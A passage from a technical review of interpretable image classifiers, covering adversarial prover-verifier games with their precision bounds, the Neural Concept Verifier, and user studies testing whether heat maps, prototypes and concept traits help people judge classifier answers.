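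$$p\ \ge\ 1-\varepsilon_c-\frac{(\kappa/\alpha)\,\varepsilon_s}{1-\varepsilon_c+(\kappa/\alpha)\,\varepsilon_s/B}.$$

$B$ is the ratio of the more common class to the rarer one, $\kappa$ describes correlations among the features, and $\alpha$ describes the strength of the adversary. If $\kappa$ and $\alpha$ are both 1, a completeness of 97 per cent and a soundness of 98 per cent guarantee a precision of 0.95, as in the example.

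Debate has no comparable bound, because the judge sees both players' evidence together. Wäldchen and colleagues construct a case in which no single piece of evidence gives any information about the class, but the judge is always right because the combined pieces identify the picture.

### Two quantities that nobody can measure

The number $\kappa$, called the asymmetric feature correlation, is large if some set of features is spread over many pictures of one class but concentrated in a few pictures of the other. Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate this with fish and fruit, but the example also works with collars and toys. Six cat pictures each show a different collar, and a seventh shows six different toys. Six dog pictures each show a different one of these toys, and a seventh shows all six collars.

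Every collar appears in one cat picture and one dog picture, so its precision is 0.5. But a judge that answers "cat" for any collar and "dog" for any toy is right about six of the seven pictures in each class. The adversary can fool it only with the two crowded pictures. Completeness and soundness are both 86 per cent, although no single collar or toy carries any information. In this collection $\kappa$ is 6. With the same $\kappa$ in the earlier example, the guaranteed precision would fall from 0.95 to 0.86, and the information from 0.71 to about 0.42 bits.

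Calculating $\kappa$ means finding the worst of all possible sets of features, which is infeasible for photographs. It can't exceed the number of features in a picture, but this limit is useful only if the helper is restricted to features such as square patches of a fixed size. If any group of pixels counts as a feature, the limit grows exponentially with the size of the picture.

The number $\alpha$ is the adversary's success rate divided by the helper's. For cats, both rates are calculated on pictures that contain evidence the helper uses for cats and the judge accepts. The adversary's rate is taken over the dogs among these pictures, and the helper's over the cats. If the adversary is only a tenth as successful as the helper, the guaranteed precision in the earlier example falls to 0.80. Measuring $\alpha$ would require knowing which dog pictures contain convincing evidence that the adversary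 failed to find. A program can try every selection of seven columns from a table with 14, since there are only 3,432, but a picture has too many possible selections to try them all.

Wäldchen and colleagues argue that $\alpha$ should be reasonably large if the adversary is at least as powerful as the helper. However, they construct a data set in which the helper's evidence is easy to find in one class, but finding it in the other requires solving an NP-hard puzzle. For $\kappa$, they expect the helper to have trouble finding a deceptive set of features even if one exists. In *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection*, Wäldchen (2023) proved that this search is NP-hard in general. The proof concerns the worst case, so particular collections may still be easy to exploit, as the one with the collars and toys is. Wäldchen warns that the result does not rule out deceptive selections.

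Experiments on simple data give the bound some support. In pictures of two handwritten digits, the same selected pixels recur often enough to measure the precision directly by counting. One selected part of a 4 occurred in 13 pictures, all of them 4s. In tests with two pairs of digits, the measured precision was always above the bound, which was calculated assuming that $\kappa$ and $\alpha$ were harmless. For very small selections, the bound was far below the measured value.

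### Trying to hide the real reason

An auditor also needs to know whether a dishonest builder could hide what the classifier uses. Wäldchen and colleagues tested this with census data. They trained a classifier to accept only men, let the helper show one column of each person's record, and penalised the helper for showing the column "sex".

With no weight on the adversary, the helper hid the "sex" column and communicated the person's sex in code, selecting "education" for men and "hours per week" for women. When the judge also had to resist the adversary, the same penalty no longer worked and the helper showed the "sex" column again. A higher penalty made the helper hide it, but accuracy fell to 45 per cent, so the discrimination stopped as well.

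Post hoc explanations were easier to manipulate. The researchers trained ordinary networks to discriminate by sex while keeping the "sex" column's attribution low under six attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation. Each network was more than 98 per cent accurate, and none of the explanations strongly highlighted "sex".

The game does not prevent the helper from using related information. When the researchers put back the column "relationship", which is closely linked to sex, the helper used it and the classifier reached 71 per cent. The evidence was informative, as the theory requires, but a person has to decide whether using it is acceptable. Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that regulators could require high completeness and soundness, and that auditors could measure soundness with their own adversary, which would need to be about as powerful as the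 builder's helper.

### Playing the game over traits

Selected pixels are hard to interpret, and it is hard to train networks to select them from large pictures. *Neural Concept Verifier*, presented at ICML 2026, applies the game to trait scores instead. For photographs, CLIP scores how well the picture matches each of 10,000 common words and two-word phrases from image captions. The helper selects 32 of these scores, and the judge, a small two-layer network, classifies the picture from them. The adversary also selects 32 scores, but only during training and testing, so the classifier in use consists of CLIP, the helper and the judge.

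The paper tests the system on ImageNet, the small pictures of CIFAR-100, and COCOLogic, a set of photographs classified by combinations of objects. The table gives accuracy in per cent. For the two systems trained in the game, this accuracy is their completeness. The concept bottleneck models use a sparse version of CLIP's trait scores.

| System | What the final classifier receives | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | COCOLogic |
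|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Concept Verifier | 32 trait scores | 83.3 | 67.0 | 75.4 |
| Game over pixels | 32 pixels (CIFAR-100) or 1,000 | 15.3 | 35.1 | 42.6 |
| Concept bottleneck model, linear head | Sparse trait scores | 75.4 | 68.6 | 58.8 |
| Concept bottleneck model, nonlinear head | Sparse trait scores | 79.3 | 69.0 | 70.1 |
| ResNet-50 | The whole picture | 81.5 | 76.0 | 65.8 |
| The same judge before the game | All 10,000 trait scores | 86.0 | 77.1 | 81.4 |

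Traits clearly work better than pixels here, although the pixel version started from a ResNet-18, a weaker network than CLIP, and was given only 32 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-100 picture. On simple computer-drawn scenes, the pixel version was about 97 per cent accurate.

The Neural Concept Verifier was more accurate than ResNet-50 on two of the three collections, but this does not show that the game improves accuracy, because the trait scores come from CLIP, which was trained on far more pictures than ResNet-50. The last row gives a fairer comparison, since the judge there uses the same CLIP scores without a helper or an adversary. Compared with that row, the game lowers accuracy by 2.6 points on CIFAR-100, 6.0 on COCOLogic and 10.0 on ImageNet. The comparison with the concept bottleneck models is also uneven, because they use a different version of the scores.

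The loss of accuracy depends on how many traits the helper may select. On ImageNet, accuracy was 56.0 per cent with four traits, 61.0 with eight, 64.6 with 16 and 69.0 with 64. A reader can check four traits much more easily than 32, so a builder may prefer four even though accuracy is 11 points lower.

### What high soundness shows

The Neural Concept Verifier's soundness was 99.99 per cent on CIFAR-100, 99.94 per cent on ImageNet and 97.9 per cent on COCOLogic. These figures mean little without the accuracy, because abstaining counts as sound. A judge that always answered "don't know" would have perfect soundness without classifying any images. The pixel version came close to this on CIFAR-100, with a soundness of 96.3 per cent and an accuracy of 15.3 per cent.

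Training against the adversary does improve soundness, however. When the judge trained only on the helper's selections, its accuracy remained high but its soundness dropped to 37.9 per cent on CIFAR-100 and 10.4 per cent on ImageNet. Even a small weight on the adversary's loss restored most of the lost soundness. But the reported soundness applies only to the kind of adversary used in training. A builder could test it further by freezing the judge and giving a new adversary more time and computing power, as Anil and colleagues did.

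Resistance to the adversary doesn't make the selected traits good explanations either. The list of 10,000 phrases includes some class names, so the most frequent traits for "candle" were "candle", "candles", "advent", "yen" and "cover". Repeating the class name hardly explains the decision, and the connection with "yen" is obscure. The scores can also leak information that the trait names don't express. Because the judge is nonlinear, the printout shows which 32 scores it used but not how it combined them, whereas the four-trait classifier can print its whole calculation.

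### Shortcuts that the adversary cannot expose

The adversary selects from existing pictures, so it can expose a misleading trait only if some picture shows that trait with the wrong class. If every cat in the training pictures wears a collar and no dog does, the adversary has no picture of a dog with a collar to select. "Collar" then has a precision of 1 in these pictures, and the judge can rely on it without penalty.

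The shortcut experiments in *Neural Concept Verifier* fit this explanation. They use CLEVR-Hans3, a set of computer-drawn scenes in which features such as a cube's grey colour coincide with a class during training but not in the test. The table compares the system with a concept bottleneck model that also has a nonlinear head.

| Training pictures without the shortcut | Neural Concept Verifier, test accuracy | Concept bottleneck model, test accuracy |
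|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 95.0% |
| 1% (105 pictures) | 97.1% | 94.8% |
| 5% (525 pictures) | 98.9% | 96.1% |
| 20% (2,100 pictures) | 98.8% | 98.1% |

Without any clean pictures, the game did not help. The Neural Concept Verifier had the highest test accuracy only on the companion collection with seven classes, where it scored 92.2 per cent against 90.7, although the paper says it was highest without limiting this to one collection. With 105 clean pictures, it was ahead on both collections. A few photographs of dogs with bell collars could therefore be very useful for a cat-or-dog classifier, provided the builder has thought of collars as a possible misleading cue.

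### Why the information bound remains unmeasured

*Neural Concept Verifier* uses the information bound as motivation but does not calculate it for the experiments, and neither $\kappa$ nor $\alpha$ is known. The paper suggests that limiting the number of active traits also limits $\kappa$, but the original limit on $\kappa$ counts every piece of evidence that a picture can supply. If each piece is a set of 32 scores out of 10,000, there are more than $10^{92}$ possible pieces. The paper gives the helper and the adversary the same design, which is a reason to expect a reasonable $\alpha$, but it does not measure $\alpha$. Counting the precision directly is also impossible, because two photographs almost never have exactly the same 32 CLIP scores.

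On ImageNet the bound would guarantee no information even if $\kappa$ and $\alpha$ were both 1. The theory covers two classes, so the paper applies it to one class against the other 999. If the classes are equally common, the initial uncertainty about whether a picture belongs to the chosen class is only 0.011 bits, and the bound guarantees some information only if the guaranteed precision exceeds 99.9 per cent. But the guaranteed precision cannot exceed the completeness, which averages 67 per cent.

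The prospects are better when there are two equally common classes and a short list of yes-or-no traits. A builder with the four cat-or-dog traits can count how many labelled photographs share the selected traits and how many of those show cats, which gives the precision without assuming anything about $\kappa$ or $\alpha$. Four traits allow only 16 selections, so a program can try all of them on each photograph instead of training an adversary.

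## Testing whether people can use the explanations

An explanation can be correct and still not help the person who reads it. Suppose the four-trait classifier mistakes a short-muzzled dog for a cat and prints "long whiskers, no long muzzle, therefore cat". The explanation is faithful, and the two traits settle the class for this classifier. But if readers accept the answer because it comes with a reason, they would have been better off without one. Researchers can find out whether this happens only by experimenting with people. They use four main tests, each of which needs its own control condition:

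| What participants do | What the test measures | Control condition |
|---|---|---|
| Study some answers with explanations, then predict the classifier's answers to new pictures | Whether they have learned how the classifier decides | The same pictures and answers without explanations, or with a map unrelated to the classifier |
| Judge whether an answer is right | Whether the explanation exposes errors | The answer and its confidence alone |
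| Correct traits, then decide | Whether corrections help | The same traits without the option to change them |
| Classify pictures with the classifier's help | Whether decisions become faster or better | The person alone, the answer alone and the classifier alone |

The controls matter because people can do well without using the explanation. If the classifier is right about 80 per cent of the pictures, someone who accepts all its answers scores 80 per cent, which may be better than they would do alone. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) avoided this problem in an experiment with text questions. Half of the AI's answers were wrong, and participants lost 25 cents of a bonus for each answer they misjudged.

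### Early experiments with heat maps and prototypes

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 experiments with 950 people in total. They compared Grad-CAM, a post hoc method, with three classifiers that have built-in explanations. In one task, participants saw a photograph of a bird and the explanation for a single answer, and judged whether the answer was right. In another, they saw explanations for four possible answers and had to pick the right one, so guessing would score 25 per cent. The species names were hidden, so people had to rely on the explanations.

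| Percentage of cases | Grad-CAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believed a right answer | 72.4 | 75.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 |
| Believed a wrong answer | 67.2 | 57.6 | 53.6 | 62.8 |
| Picked the right answer out of four, when the classifier was right | 71.2 | 45.6 | 54.5 | 33.8 |

With every explanation method, people believed more than half of the classifier's wrong answers. Neither built-in nor post hoc explanations performed better overall. People did best with Grad-CAM when they could compare four explanations, but they also believed the most wrong answers with it. When the classifier was wrong, people using Grad-CAM picked the right answer only 26.4 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing.

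The comparison is also uneven, because Kim and colleagues had to simplify the prototype methods. ProtoTree's tree had 511 decision points, but participants made only the last two decisions. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE hid the strength of each match and sorted the prototypes by class, which many of these classifiers do not do. The correlation between ProtoTree's similarity scores and participants' own ratings was only 0.06, so the patches that the network scored as similar were not the ones that looked similar to people.

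In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested whether people could learn to predict a classifier's answers. In each of three rounds, their 1,150 participants studied five pictures with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers to seven new ones without explanations. While studying, one group saw heat maps, another saw none, and a third saw maps of visually striking areas, computed without the classifier. The third group was included in case any extra picture made people pay more attention.

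The first classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by the background. In the last round, people who had studied Grad-CAM maps correctly predicted 84.1 per cent of its answers, compared with 62.9 per cent without maps and 61.4 per cent with the unrelated maps. Three other kinds of heat map helped people predict a leaf classifier's answers, and the best raised their accuracy by about 13 per cent relative to no explanation. But none of the six methods helped people predict the answers of a classifier that often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

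Colin and colleagues suggest that heat maps fail in such cases because they show where to look but not what to look for. A map that highlights the ears of both foxes doesn't show which ear shape matters. When a classifier relies on the snow behind a husky, highlighting the snow is enough. This favors explanations that name traits, although the experiment did not test any. They also found that the usual automatic measures of faithfulness did not predict which maps helped people, so those measures can't replace a user study.

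Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 people whether a classifier's labels were right. Everyone saw the label and its confidence, and some also saw a heat map or the three most similar training pictures from the predicted class. For everyday objects, people's accuracy was 72.4 per cent with the label and confidence alone, 72.6 with a Grad-CAM heat map and 76.1 with the similar pictures. For dog breeds, the figures were 61.7, 60.6 and 57.2 per cent, so the similar pictures made people less accurate. Three photographs of the wrong breed may convince people who don't know the breeds that the label is right.

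These figures include pictures that the researchers had altered to fool the classifier. Heat maps looked more useful on ordinary pictures of everyday objects, where people reached 84.8 per cent with the classifier's confidence alone and up to 88.8 per cent with a map. But one of the maps came from a program that finds the most prominent object without using the classifier, and people who saw it improved by a similar amount. Much of the benefit therefore probably came from pointing out the object rather than explaining the classifier.

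### Traits that people can inspect and change

In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) report the largest of the recent experiments on traits. They asked 342 people to tell two species of sparrow apart and another 363 to spot fraudulent emails. Each person judged ten items with help from a concept bottleneck model that used six traits, such as "striped chest". The model classified eight of the ten correctly. The table shows the percentage of items that people judged correctly.

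| Help | Sparrows | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73 | 76 |
| Label | 79 | 81 |
| Label and traits | 82 | 83 |
| Label and traits that people could change | 83 | 83 |

Most of the improvement came from the label. The further gain from traits was not statistically significant in either task, and people who saw traits were only two or three percentage points more accurate than the model alone. Traits did help when the model misclassified an email. People who saw them judged 68 per cent of these emails correctly, compared with 55 per cent for people who saw only the label.

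About a third of the participants who could change traits never did. Among those who did, accuracy on sparrows was 86 per cent, significantly better than with the label alone. They may have been more motivated, but Bogani and colleagues think this cannot be the whole explanation, because excluding the inactive participants made no such difference for emails. They recommend traits for tasks users find difficult, provided the traits are easy to see.

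Koh and colleagues' simulated user always knew the correct value of a trait. Real people changed only 33 per cent of the wrong sparrow traits, and they also changed 5 per cent of the right ones. The photographs were easier than those a system would be given in use, because Bogani and colleagues chose pictures that showed all six traits clearly and checked the labels by hand.

Smaller experiments also show that corrections do not guarantee better decisions. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) had 12 dermatology specialists diagnose skin conditions with a model that classified about 70 per cent of the pictures correctly. Doctors who changed traits were right in 78.6 per cent of cases, and those who didn't were right in 78.0 per cent. When the doctors changed no traits, they agreed with the model 82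 per cent of the time, which suggests too much trust. When they did change traits, they agreed with its original answer 66 per cent of the time. But doctors may change traits mainly when they already doubt the answer, so the difference does not show that changing traits reduces overtrust.

### Trials with doctors

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) found a small benefit from explanations. Seventy-six dermatologists each diagnosed 16 pictures of moles and melanomas, first with only the AI's label and later with the label plus a written trait and the region that showed it. Average accuracy rose from 79.9 to 82.7 per cent, or less than half a picture per doctor. The standardised effect was 0.29 (0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium). Accuracy rose for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for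 22.

Each doctor saw the same 16 pictures twice, first with the label alone, so practice may account for part of the gain. Chanda and colleagues think this unlikely because doctors seldom remember medical images. The AI produced the diagnosis and the traits as separate outputs, unlike a concept bottleneck model. The trial is therefore not evidence that the explanations are faithful, because the traits could have helped the doctors even if they were not the reasons for the AI's diagnosis.

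Prototypes have had less testing. According to *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of medical imaging, the only study that tested them with clinicians is *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025). Ten clinicians estimated fetal age from ultrasound images. Their average error was 23.5 days without help, 15.7 days with the model's estimate and 14.3 days when they also saw prototypes. The improvement from adding prototypes was not significant. The model's own average error was 9.4 days, and most of the clinicians would have been more accurate if they had used its estimates unchanged.

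Individual clinicians' reactions varied widely around the average. One clinician agreed with 49 per cent of the model's estimates before seeing the prototypes and 98 per cent afterwards, while another's agreement fell from 97 to 69 per cent. Nothing Nicolson and colleagues knew about the clinicians beforehand, including their experience, predicted who would benefit. But clinicians who later called the explanations helpful had usually improved, so a hospital could try the explanations with each clinician and keep them only for those who benefit.

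Explanations did not make these clinicians faster. They took 17.2 seconds per picture with the estimate alone and 19.6 with prototypes, but the difference was not significant. *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* used a similar three-step design for diabetic eye disease, with up to 12 boxes marking the evidence. Only six ophthalmologists took part, and three of them co-wrote the paper, so the reported gains in speed and accuracy need to be confirmed with independent image readers.

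### Trust in wrong answers

The most serious failure is an explanation that makes people believe a wrong answer. Kim and colleagues found this with all four methods they tested. Users of *EPIC* (2025), which adds prototypes to an already trained classifier, similarly recognised right answers but had trouble spotting wrong ones.

One cause may be that people treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence without examining its content. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes an experiment with this result, and a study in which detailed, fluent reasons from GPT-4 led readers of brain scans to defer to wrong recommendations. In the first experiment, people handled the AI's mistakes best under the conditions they liked and trusted least, so asking users whether they like an explanation is a poor test of whether they can use it. Kim and colleagues' participants would have given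 up explanations only for a classifier 6 to 11 points more accurate, although the explanations had hardly helped them find mistakes.

One remedy is to have the reader check the picture again. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) had 56 medical students and doctors look for fluid around the lungs in 24 chest X-rays. They scripted the AI's advice to be wrong for six of the X-rays. Half of the participants could open a card that listed where to look and which signs to look for, without repeating the diagnosis. A card for the cat would read "check whether the pupils are slits" and leave out "therefore cat".

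The cards made people check more. When the advice was wrong, people with cards moved their eyes between the advice and the X-ray 8.5 times on average, compared with 6.0 times without cards, and looked at the X-ray for 5.1 seconds instead of 4.3. They rejected 56.5 per cent of the wrong advice, compared with 51.2 per cent without cards, but still accepted more than four in ten wrong recommendations. Han and colleagues do not treat the higher rejection rate as proof of better diagnosis.

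*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* recommends requiring users to answer a question, such as why the AI might be wrong, before they can accept its advice. For the cat-or-dog classifier, the program could ask the user to mark each trait as present or absent before it shows the class. This would take more time, and a builder would have to test whether it reduces errors or only annoys users.

### How many traits a person can check

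Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, measured how well people cope with longer lists of traits. In their study, 125 participants marked which traits they could see in photographs of scenes and guessed which of four classes the classifier had chosen. The program added up the explanation's weights for the marked traits.

| Traits in the list | Present traits that people recognised | Median time per picture | Classifier's answer predicted |
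|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |

Ramaswamy and colleagues chose only pictures for which marking every trait correctly would give the right prediction, so all the errors came from people misjudging traits. A control group that saw ten example pictures per class instead of traits predicted 60.0 per cent of the answers correctly and took only 11.6 seconds per picture. When participants could choose the number of traits, 82 per cent preferred 8, 16 or 32 and 6 per cent preferred 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using fewer than 32, but their results support using eight, since longer lists took more time without improving the predictions.

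This is a problem for explanations whose guarantee depends on every trait in the list. If a reader recognised each trait with a probability of 0.72, independently of the others, they would confirm every trait in a two-trait explanation about half the time, but in an eight-trait explanation only 7 per cent of the time. A reader could check the two-trait sets of the cat-or-dog classifier, but not the 32 trait scores of the Neural Concept Verifier or the 99 prototypes that ProtoPNet needed on average for a proof about pet breeds. Even at the 1.4 seconds per trait that people spent on the longest list, checking 99 prototypes would take more than two minutes, and the prototypes are unnamed patches, which are probably harder to judge than named traits.

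A program could show a short list of traits first and the rest on request. Chanda and colleagues displayed only the trait their AI was most confident about, and they suggest this is one reason their explanations helped more than those in an earlier trial, which displayed every trait. But the short list must not hide evidence against the answer. For example, a reader who sees only "long whiskers" cannot know the classifier also found a long muzzle.

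A reader shown hundreds of proved pixels would see a shaded region and use it like a heat map, rather than check the pixels one by one. The shading doesn't show that the proof covers only small changes to the other pixels.

None of the experiments described here tested formally proved explanations, so they don't show whether a proof helps the reader. A suitable test would give one group a proved set of traits or pixels and another group an unproved set of the same size, then ask both whether the classifier would keep its answer after a particular change to the picture. The test should include pictures that the classifier gets wrong, because a wrong answer can also have a proved sufficient set, and readers may take "proved" to mean that the answer is correct.
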